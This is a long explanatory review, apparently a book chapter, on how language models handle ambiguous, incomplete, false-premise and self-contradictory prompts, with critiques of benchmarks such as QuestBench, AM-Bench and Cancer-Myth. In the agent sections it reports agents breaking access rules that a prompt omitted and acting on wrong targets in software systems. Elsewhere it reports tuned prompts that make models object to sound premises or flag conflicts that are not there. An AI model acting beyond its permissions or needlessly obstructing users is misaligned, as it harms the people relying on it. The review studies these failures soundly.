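Context and likelihood often settle what an ambiguous request means, so a model that guesses will often be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could mean that the same person keeps crashing, though nobody reads it that way. A model that asked about every such possibility would be very annoying to use. The train question can be just as easy to interpret if the user has already mentioned a 9:30 job interview.

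The benchmarks don't measure how often this happens with real requests. Dutta and colleagues give every reading equal weight, so a model that guesses without saying so scores badly even if it picks the most common reading. If 95% of people who ask about the Harry Potter film mean the cinema release, a model that always answers 16 November is right for 95% of them, but in this test it satisfies only one of two simulated users. GPT-5.4's 31.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often it guesses correctly in ordinary use. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask the people who wrote the questions what they meant.

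There is some evidence that people read the same text differently. On the search questions behind AmbigQA, annotators' answers matched only 49.2% of the time, which Min and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguity. Some of those mismatches are trivial because the comparison required identical text, so "Michael Jordan" doesn't match "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". Agreement on AmbiEnt's ambiguous items was also very low when people could choose only one label, but most of those items came from a process that looked for disagreement.

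Extra context doesn't always resolve ambiguity either. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on unambiguous ones, so the gap widened. The passages couldn't show what the user had in mind. They also made the models less likely to ask for clarification, even though AmbigQA's annotators discovered many of the ambiguities by reading Wikipedia.

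A model whose guesses are usually right can also fail the same people repeatedly. Dutta and colleagues found that models tended to choose the globally dominant reading, such as the US version of something over the UK one, or a film over a radio programme. They sometimes did this even when the user had explicitly asked for the other. *It Depends* (2025) cites a similar finding that when users ask for a simple-language definition of a word with several meanings, models tend to give only the most prominent one. A model could therefore give a British user the American answer every time and still have a high average score.

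The objection is still a good reason not to count every possible second reading as a flaw. If the user has mentioned the morning interview, a reader can tell what "by 9" means, so the missing "a.m." is only a wording flaw and an invariance test with the 8:14 as its answer is fair. If the user hasn't mentioned the interview, the omission is a content flaw. A tester can tell the two apart by showing the whole prompt to several people and asking each what the user wants, as Liu and colleagues did with the sentence about the cat. If they split seven to two, the prompt needs more than one reference answer.

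## Missing information

If a user leaves "from York" out of the train question, the model has to ask for the departure station, find it some other way, or guess. It can answer both readings of an ambiguous request, but it can't answer for every station in the country.

Most requests leave something out, and it usually doesn't matter. Someone who asks for a birthday message for their sister may not give a length or a tone, but a model can choose something short and warm, and the user can ask for a change. If someone asks for train times without giving a departure station, the model has no similar default to use.

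### Details a model can supply and details it can't

Researchers use "underspecified" for both cases. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use a stricter definition, in which a problem is underspecified only if nobody could work out the answer from the information given. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If she started with x₀ eggs, ate x₁ and has y left, then:

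y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1

Nobody can calculate y without x₀. A model might answer 11 because eggs often come in dozens, but that would only be a guess.

As with ambiguity, what counts as missing depends on context. If the user mentioned earlier that they live in York, the model can reasonably assume that the journey starts there. But the prompt needs a length limit if the birthday message has to fit on a small gift tag.

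### How well models guess unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that users might want but haven't stated. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. One requirement was to warn travellers about the weather. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checkers recorded which of the 20 the responses met. The checkers that used a language model matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

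Models met requirements 22.6% less often on average when the prompt didn't state them. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers count as guessing it. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances.

The 98% threshold is strict. A model that warned about bad weather 95 times out of 100 would count as not having guessed, so the 41.1% doesn't mean that models ignored the other requirements. "Guess" may also give models too much credit, because a model that starts every answer with a summary meets the summary requirement without working out anything about the user.

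The guesses also changed between model versions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. This is mainly a problem for developers, whose prompts have to keep working for months. Yang and colleagues point out that a chat user usually needs only one satisfactory response.

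Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 together. The researchers then used a program to search for the best subset to state. This improved average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by leaving out requirements the model met anyway.

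The 60 requirements are not equally important. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important, so some users might not care if it were missing.

### Code written from flawed descriptions

Programming benchmarks are useful for studying missing information because their tests show whether a program does what the author wanted. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) started with HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems, and MBPP, which has 974. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each problem description in three ways.

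| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a function to get the n smallest items from a dataset. |
| Incomplete | Write a function to get items from a dataset. |
| Ambiguous | Write a function to select the smallest of a data group. |
| Contradictory | The original, with "but return one item only" added |

Five researchers reviewed the rewrites. They judged 85% realistic and 93% to contain the intended flaw, and the team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote code from each version, and the code counted as correct if it passed the original tests. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model.

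| Description | HumanEval problems solved | Wrong, of programs that ran | MBPP problems solved | Wrong, of programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 27% | 42.1% | 46% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 50% | 24.3% | 63% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 54% | 25.6% | 61% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 92% | 17.0% | 76% |

Incomplete descriptions caused relative drops of 33% on HumanEval and 42% on MBPP. Contradictions caused the largest losses. Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 percentage points, but contradictions caused an average loss of 61 points on HumanEval.

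They also report that 60–90% of the code that compiled was semantically wrong (it ran but did the wrong thing). This range is rough. The published rates are shares of all programs, including those that crashed. Of the programs that ran, 34–94% were wrong when the descriptions were flawed, depending on the model and the flaw. Even with the original MBPP descriptions, 36–59% of running programs were wrong, so the flaws can't have caused all of the errors.

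Here, a program is "wrong" if it fails tests written for the original description. If the prompt is only for "items from a dataset", a function that returns the first three items satisfies it but still fails. A function that follows the instruction "return one item only" can also fail. The scores therefore measure how often a model recovers the intention behind the original description. This matters to users, but no model could do it reliably for every rewrite, and a model that responded with a question about how many items to return would score zero.

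Other incomplete versions lose almost no information. One changes "the first duplicate element in a given array of integers" to "the first duplicate in an array", and most programs would be the same for both. The incomplete set therefore omits some details that a model can infer and some that it can't, and the size of the drop depends on the proportion of each. Some rewrites omit the function's name. If the tests call the function by its original name, a correct program with another name would fail.

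Larbi and colleagues also asked the models directly whether 300 original and 300 flawed descriptions were clear. The best model scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that code models can't reliably detect these flaws, which is fair for the seven models they tested, but the newest of those date from 2024.

### Why running code hides the flaw

An error is harder to notice when a program runs than when it crashes, because the user sees a plausible result and has to compare it with what they intended, which the prompt never fully stated.

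One of the original problems is to find the volume of a triangular prism. In a vague version, the prism became a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model wrote a function that calculates the area of a triangle. The function runs and returns a number, so someone who doesn't already know the right volume could easily accept the answer.

The benchmark catches this error because its tests contain the missing information. A user who forgot to mention a requirement may also forget to test it. Errors can go unnoticed outside programming too. If a traveller doesn't mention that they are starting from Sheffield, the answer "Take the 8:14" looks just as convincing even if that train leaves from another city.

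Benchmark authors also omit information from prompts. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. It counted a prompt as underspecified if the prompt omitted a requirement that most models with passing attempts had skipped. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives an extreme example from a real software project, where the whole instruction was "do-while loop". A robustness test that treats such prompts as clean will underestimate the effect of missing information.

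### Choosing the one useful question

A model that detects a gap must also ask for the right information. QuestBench tests this with problems that lack exactly one essential fact. The model must choose, from a list, a question whose answer would make the problem solvable. In the egg problem, it should ask how many eggs Janet had at the start, not how many she ate, because the problem already gives that number.

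The problems cover maths, logic and planning. The maths problems are written in words and as equations. Each logic problem consists of rules about a person ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn") and a question about whether something is true of her. In the planning problems, the task is to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when the starting position is only partly known.

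| Problem | Average number of choices | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in words | 3.5 | 91.3% | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Maths as equations | 3.5 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Logic | 37.9 | 49.9% | 27.4% | 30.1% |
| Planning | 46.0 | 42.3% | 24.5% | 7.5% |

Some of the difference comes from the number of choices, because guessing works much better with three or four options than with 38. The problems also differ in how many steps separate the missing fact from the answer. A simple search program that works backwards from the goal for up to ten steps finds the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems, so the task is laborious for a model but doesn't require a complicated method.

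Li and colleagues argue that asking the right question takes more than the ability to solve the complete problem. To test this, they kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Scores on planning rose, but scores on logic hardly changed. The logic result is weak evidence, because the filter may have mostly kept problems that models had guessed correctly. Each answer is either true or false, and a model had to solve only one completed version of a problem for that problem to be kept. Even for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the filter kept 1,101 of 1,150 problems, although the model chose the right question only 0.1% of the time.

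QuestBench is also easier than a conversation in that its list contains the right question, so the model doesn't have to think of it. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### When the details arrive one at a time

Users often supply missing details in follow-up messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits a complete instruction into pieces and reveals them over several turns to test whether models can use details supplied this way.

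In one of their maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the first message is only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user simulator, a small GPT model, then reveals at most one more piece of information per turn, such as how fast Jay works or how many snowballs he wants. It chooses the piece that best fits the conversation, so it can respond to a clarifying question. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out.

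The researchers split 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including maths, programming and database queries. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. On the main set of tasks, average scores fell from about 90 with the full instruction to 65 with the split one. The average relative drop across all models and tasks was 39%. For example, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

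In a control, the models received all the pieces in one message, as a list, and scored 95.1% as well as with the original instructions. The drop therefore comes mainly from receiving the information gradually, rather than from splitting the instructions.

Most of the loss came from less consistent results across runs of the same instruction. The models' scores in their better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then keep those assumptions when given the real details. A further test on GPT-4o supports this explanation. Repeating all the information in a final message raised its score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below its 93.0 with the full instruction from the start.

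The method can be harder on a model than real use, because a reply with questions about three missing facts gets only one answered, while a real user might answer all three. It can also be easier, because the conversation always ends up containing all the necessary information, and the model gets several attempts at tasks with a right answer. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem in the two GPT models the researchers checked.

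Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation that models are unreliable. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report a method that substantially reduces the drop. The two accounts overlap, because Laban and Hayashi also found only a modest loss in models' best performance, and an early wrong assumption about a missing detail is a mismatch of intent.

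### When people describe the case themselves

All of these studies removed information on purpose. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford in which people decided what to tell the model. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, and 1,298 adults in the UK each read up to two. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or health websites.

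When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

Missing information explains part of this gap. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message contained only some of the facts needed. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

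But omissions can't explain most of the loss. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, about 26 points lower than when they had the whole scenario. The participants' own answers were at least another 34 points lower. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a right answer, when people had to pick it out from an average of 2.2 suggestions, most of them wrong. The first drop may also have causes other than omissions, since people asked narrower questions than the researchers did, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

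The participants read about an imaginary patient and had all the facts in front of them. Someone with a real headache might remember more, or might not know that its sudden onset is important. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients for this reason.

The trial also raises doubts about tests that use simulated users. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' scores on a scenario had no relationship with how well real people did on it. Laban and Hayashi's results also depend on a simulator, although the two present their results as evidence about models, not users.

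All three models in the trial date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models. More recent evidence suggests that models still interview less well than clinicians. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric appointments, the best models scored higher than human experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) but lower on professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25).

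### Agents that guess or ask

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. Missing information is riskier with agents, because an agent may act on a wrong guess before the user sees anything.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results on recent models. It uses 48 computer tasks and six flawed versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, were tested in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

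| What is unclear | Example of missing information | Main effect, compared with the complete task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prompt names a file but not what to produce from it | Completion fell by 57.2 points |
| Context | The prompt doesn't identify the authoritative data source | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens, with no gain in success |
| Constraints | The prompt omits a ban on access to certain material | Completion fell by 2.1 points and compliance by 73.0 |

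The effects in the table average the ambiguous and missing versions. In all three groups, missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did.

When a prompt omits constraints, the agent still finishes the job, so the user has no obvious reason to check whether it broke a rule, as with code that runs but does the wrong thing. However, the 73-point fall is partly due to the experiment's design. The evaluators checked for violations of the original rules even when the prompt no longer mentioned them, and the researchers had provided tools that broke those rules, so an agent could comply only by luck or unusual caution.

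The results for goals have the opposite problem. If an agent stopped to ask what the user wanted, nobody replied, and the run counted as incomplete. Some of the 57.2-point fall therefore represents good behaviour. To estimate how much the questions could have helped, Huang and colleagues adjusted the score of each run:

adjusted score = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the same system's success rate on the complete version of the task. Suppose an agent asks in three of ten runs, fails all three, and succeeds 80% of the time with complete information. The adjustment raises its success rate by 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the user's reply supplies all the missing information.

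By this estimate, the agents' questions could have fixed much of the unfinished work but few of the runs that broke a rule, probably because an agent has little reason to ask about a ban it doesn't know exists. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so results for a model in one harness may not carry over to another.

Other studies also find large differences in how often agents ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, a wrong assumption could already have affected many steps. The tasks come from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark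 that removes information from long tasks in a controlled way.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on instructions for managing software systems, where a wrong guess can change or delete the wrong thing. It used 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. Agents mostly acted on the wrong target when the instruction didn't clearly identify the right one. Signs that an action could affect a large part of the system had only a weak effect on what they did, although a careful person would be more likely to check in such cases.

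### When users want the gaps filled

People leave things out because they expect a competent assistant to fill them in, so these results don't mean that models should ask about everything they haven't been told. A model that asked about the length, tone and layout of a birthday message would be less useful than one that just wrote it. The earlier figure of about 30% for Claude.ai conversations excludes cases where the model filled a gap and the user was satisfied.

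Users also can't always provide the detail that a benchmark would. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on realistic requests, notes that users may not know which information is valuable, and doesn't recommend that they write every request like a benchmark's issue report. It suggests that an agent could either ask specific questions before it starts or infer the intended behaviour from the request and the existing code. Inference is often the better option for a coding agent, because a project's files can show which conventions to follow, and asking about something the agent could look up wastes the user's time.

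This is a good argument for letting models fill in length, tone and format, and for letting them look things up. It doesn't justify filling in the departure station when the model can't find it in the conversation or with the available tools. The argument is also weaker for permissions, because a user may be happy for an agent to choose a file name but not to give itself permission to open confidential files.

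When a model needs to ask a question, it should choose one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to choose questions about programming tasks by how relevant they were and whether a user was likely to know the answer. In tests with a simulated user, the trained model performed as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions (3.0 per task instead of 5.1). Bean and colleagues' participants might have benefited from the same approach. A person with a headache may not think to mention how quickly it started, but can easily answer if asked.

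## False premises and contradictory instructions

The question "Which platform does the York to Leeds sleeper train leave from this Friday?" has a false premise, because no such train runs. Asking the user for more detail would help if the prompt had left out the departure station, but it doesn't help here. A model that gives a platform number accepts the false premise, and so does one that replies "I don't know which platform it uses", even though it invents nothing. The model should say that there is no sleeper, and ideally mention the last evening train.

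Linguists call an assumption of this kind a *presupposition*. It remains when the sentence is negated. Someone who says "The sleeper leaves from platform 3" assumes that the train exists, and so does someone who says "The sleeper doesn't leave from platform 3". If the user instead asks openly about the false claim, as in "Is there a sleeper from York to Leeds?", the model can simply answer "no", and the question states the claim it should check.

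A prompt can contradict itself without making a false claim about the world. For example, no response can follow both instructions in "Name one train only, and list three." A model can detect this conflict from the prompt alone, but detecting the false premise about the sleeper requires some knowledge of trains.

### Questions that people really asked

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design that later tests build on. It collected questions from online forums where people go for explanations, found false premises in 25% of them, and paired each false premise with a correction. The models it tested could identify a question's assumptions moderately well but struggled to judge whether an assumption was true, largely because they had trouble retrieving relevant evidence.

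CREPE's questions with and without false premises come from the same forum. In some other tests, the two groups differ in genre and vocabulary, so a model can separate them by style without checking any facts. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used a balanced sample of 1,000 CREPE questions and asked models directly whether the premises were sound. The results ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

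Matched pairs of questions control for style more tightly. One of the four datasets used by Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* creates false premises by swapping a name in a true fact. It pairs "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" with the same question about Goethe's real mother. The wording doesn't reveal which premise is false, but nobody would ask the false version. Real mistakes are more plausible. For example, a search query in another of the datasets assumes the *Titanic* was built in Southampton, when it was built in Belfast.

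### Patients' questions about cancer

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) started with 25 questions from a cancer support website. Three oncologists rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for those by licensed social workers. But models often failed to correct patients' misconceptions. In one example, a user says that their mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions have said there will be no treatment, then asks what to expect. The model described palliative care, when it should have said that even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

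The researchers then built a larger test:

1. They collected 994 myths about cancer treatment.
2. They had a model write patients' questions that took a myth for granted, and had the same model answer them.
3. They kept questions whose answers failed to address the myth, as judged by GPT-4o.
4. Oncologists reviewed 888 of these and accepted 585. They found no false premise in another 150, which became a control set.

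GPT-5 fully corrected the false premise in 42.1% of the 585 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in 5.8%.

These figures don't estimate how often the models mislead real patients, because the test includes only questions that a model got wrong. GPT-4o's score is especially hard to interpret, since over half of the candidate questions came from its own failures. Some items are also debatable. One user plans regular whole-body skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often to book them. The test's correction is that melanoma can also develop in places a dermatologist doesn't usually examine, such as the eyes. This is useful information, but the user didn't clearly assume otherwise.

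The failure rate of a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, varied greatly with the choice of questions. With a plain prompt, it ignored or reinforced the false premise in 69% of the Cancer-Myth questions that Wang and colleagues used, but in only 15% of questions from real web searches. The two sets also differ in subject matter, so how the questions were selected may not explain the whole gap.

### Errors that nobody mentions

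*Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng et al., 2025) tests whether models handle errors in a prompt without being told to look for them. Its benchmark has 14 types of error in four groups, and separate scores for noticing an error, correcting it accurately and advising the user on how to improve the prompt. The scores below are F1 scores for GPT-4o, which saw only the prompt.

| Group | Example | Noticing | Correcting | Advising |
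|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | "Whear can I find the histori of the renowns Renaissance art?" | 6.5 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| Incomplete information | "Why did the system fail to increase output?" | 40.6 | 7.8 | 48.4 |
| Factual | A question about the Wright brothers' first flight "in New York City in 1920" | 73.0 | 41.6 | 22.3 |
| Logical | A question about kennels, "since all dogs can fly" | 41.5 | 30.9 | 18.4 |

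A model that answers the misspelled Renaissance question without comment is doing what most users want, which weakens Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to handle language errors. The benchmark treats a wording flaw like a content flaw, and this lowers the overall averages (37.0 for GPT-4o and 50.8 for Claude 3.5, the best model). The factual group is the closest to false premises, and GPT-4o did best on it.

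Telling a model to check a question for mistakes can help it catch a false premise. In one example, GPT-4o was told that the Spanish district of Ortegal has three municipalities, given the name of one, and asked for the other two. It supplied two names, one of them wrong. When told to check the question for mistakes first, it pointed out that the district has four municipalities and named the other three.

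The benchmark's main comparison supplements an instruction to check for errors with worked examples, step-by-step prompting, or training on similar errors. The table shows F1 scores for detecting errors.

| Model | Prompt alone | One example | Three examples | Step by step | Trained on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.1 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
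| Yi 1.5 34B | 46.4 | 68.3 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 97.8 |

Half of the prompts are correct, so a model that labeled every prompt faulty would score 66.7. The seemingly large gains from one example may mean that the models became more likely to label any prompt faulty, without becoming much better at telling good prompts from bad.

The near-perfect scores after training have another weakness, because the correct prompts come from TriviaQA, an existing set of trivia questions, while GPT-4o generated the faulty ones. A trained model could learn to recognise the source of a prompt rather than the flaw in it, a problem CREPE avoids.

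### Conflicting instructions in one prompt

The tests with contradictory coding tasks described earlier scored every program against the original description. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead recorded how the model handled the conflict. The researchers started with 100 writing and question-answering tasks, had GPT-4o add requirements on matters such as content, length and style, and then appended a requirement that conflicted with an earlier one. For instance, one prompt requires an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. Annotators removed or revised doubtful conflicts, such as the one between "150–200 words" and "brief".

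When the researchers asked the models whether a prompt contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 87.3 and GPT-4o had 84.9. When they sent prompts with one or two conflicts without asking about them, GPT-4o answered without mentioning any in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a conflict in 45% of cases. It asked the user to clarify in 36%, and in 9% it chose a solution and said so.

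The researchers also tried telling four models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found.

| Model | Asks about a real conflict, not told to check | Asks about a real conflict, told to check | Asks about a conflict that isn't there, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

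None of the models asked about a non-existent conflict without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o interrupted the user over 40% of perfectly consistent prompts.

He and colleagues consider a clarifying question the best response, because it leaves the decision to the user. For an email, though, a draft with a note such as "I kept it to five sentences" may be quicker. Models also tended to follow whichever conflicting requirement came later. That is reasonable if the user changed their mind while typing, but a user who forgot the earlier requirement won't find out that the model dropped it.

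### Challenging sound premises

If a test contains only false premises, a model can get full marks by objecting to everything. Testers therefore also need similar questions with true premises, where the model loses marks for objecting.

Answerable control questions also help to explain a bad score. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on the user's own device invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, but refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Its problem was therefore recognising which questions it shouldn't answer, rather than a general habit of refusing.

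Wang and colleagues scored both kinds of question on mirrored scales from 1 to 5. A 5 means the model fully corrected a false premise or answered a sound question without challenging it. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash got a 5 on cancer questions when it had no reference material.

| Method | False premise | Sound premise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29% | 100% |
| Decides first whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
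| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% |

A test without controls would rank the second and third methods far above the others. In use, they would be nearly unbearable.

To estimate overall performance, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat and found false premises in about 13%. They then weighted the average scores accordingly:

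overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on sound premises

They conclude that the plain prompt is best and that better correction of false premises consistently hurts performance on sound ones. The model tuned on both kinds of question, in the last row of the table, is a partial exception. It averages 3.01 on false premises and 4.89 on sound ones, for an overall score of 4.65, compared with 2.19, 5.00 and 4.63 for the plain prompt. Averaged over all four amounts of reference material in the experiment, the two are level. Tuning therefore corrected many more false premises with almost no overall loss, at least for this model on this dataset.

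The weight of 13% is itself uncertain. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be 8% or 20%, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in fields such as medicine. Zhu and colleagues' results show why this matters. A tuned prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false premises from 41% to 88%, but lowered it on the sound controls from 96% to 68%. (The abstract's figures, 80% correct and 41% false alarms, don't match the paper's own table for this model.) If p is the share of questions with a false premise and both errors are equally bad, the prompt breaks even when:

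0.47 × p = 0.28 × (1 − p), so p = 0.37

Below 37%, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra corrections. But a missed correction may be worse than a false alarm. A patient who keeps believing that a treatable cancer is untreatable could lose much more than one who reads an unnecessary warning. The control questions are also unusually hard, because a model wrote them to contain a myth and oncologists later found that they didn't. Ordinary questions would probably cause fewer false alarms.

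Wang and colleagues trace the false alarms to weak fact-checking. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash true assumptions from the cancer controls, without reference material, it labelled only 33% of them true. It had to answer "true" or "false" and could not answer "can't tell". This format is a poor fit for patients' questions, which can include personal details, such as a relative's diagnosis, that no model can look up.

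The scoring scales also give little credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a model has no timetable and replies, "I can't confirm that a York to Leeds sleeper runs, so check before you travel." The answer is honest whether or not the train exists, but it would get about 3 out of 5 on either scale.

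## Does a typo score predict robustness to other flaws?

The case against relying on typo tests has three premises:

1. Flaws other than typos are common in real prompts.
2. These flaws change how well models do.
3. A model's typo score doesn't show how well it handles them.

If all three are true, a test that contains only typos leaves a gap.

The first premise is well supported for missing information, which played a part in about 30% of a large sample of Claude.ai conversations, but there is no reliable count for most other flaws. The second premise has the strongest support. Dialect, ambiguity, missing details, false premises and contradictions all affected the results of the tests described above, although some of those tests penalised models for reasonable responses.

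The third premise is harder to check, because researchers have to test several kinds of flaw on the same models. It could mean that a typo score predicts how much damage other flaws do, or that it predicts how models rank on those flaws. A model that loses 5% to typos might lose 40% when details are missing, and the best model on typos might be one of the worst on missing details. If missing details did twice as much damage as typos to every model, the typo score would understate the damage but still rank the models correctly. Someone choosing between models mainly needs the ranking, while someone deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs the amount of damage.

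### Removed words in health questions

Joshi's 2026 experiment, published in *JMIR AI*, compares typos with two other kinds of damage. A GPT model and a Llama model judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts into three groups of diseases, and answered questions about medical notes. BlueBERT, a smaller model for medical text, did only the first two tasks. The GPT and Llama prompts included five worked examples.

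A program changed nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in one of three ways:

| Variation | Example | Low, medium and high levels |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | "discharge" becomes "dicsharge" | 10%, 30% and 50% of characters |
| Homophones | "disease" becomes "decease" | 10%, 20% and 30% of words |
| Removed words | "quality of life" becomes "quality of" | 10%, 30% and 50% of words |

Each variation produced 24 results, from eight combinations of model and task at three levels. Joshi sorted the results by how far each score was from that of the original text.

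| Variation | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Scores held steady or improved in 15 of the 24 typo results but only 8 of the 24 results for removed words, which also included all four of the worst drops. Removed words differed statistically significantly from each of the other two variations (p = 0.02 and 0.03), but the effect sizes were small (about 0.13). Typos and homophones had almost the same effect overall, although homophones hurt question answering more and typos hurt the other two tasks more.

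This comparison is hard to interpret because the flaws were applied in different amounts. At the highest levels, the program deleted half of the words but replaced only 30% with homophones, so deletion had more chance to do damage. Typos and deletions also have no common unit. A misspelled word does less damage than a missing one, but nobody can say how many typos are equivalent to one deletion.

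Random deletion is also an unrealistic imitation of how people leave things out. It can remove "life" from "quality of life", a word that people rarely forget and readers can easily restore. But a user who forgets to mention York writes a fluent sentence with no visible gap. The reference answers also stayed the same, so a model could not improve its score by asking for the missing word.

Some of the improvements may not be real. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had "digestive system disease" as its official label, but the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumour), which seems just as reasonable. When the program damaged the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label, so losing relevant information raised its score.

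A typo score would therefore have overestimated how well the models in this study cope with missing words. The study provides little evidence about whether models would rank in the same order on both flaws, because it tested only three.

### A worked rank correlation

Suppose a tester measures five models' relative drops on typos and on ambiguous requests, then ranks the models on each flaw from the smallest drop (1) to the largest (5).

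| Model | Rank on typos | Rank on ambiguity | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

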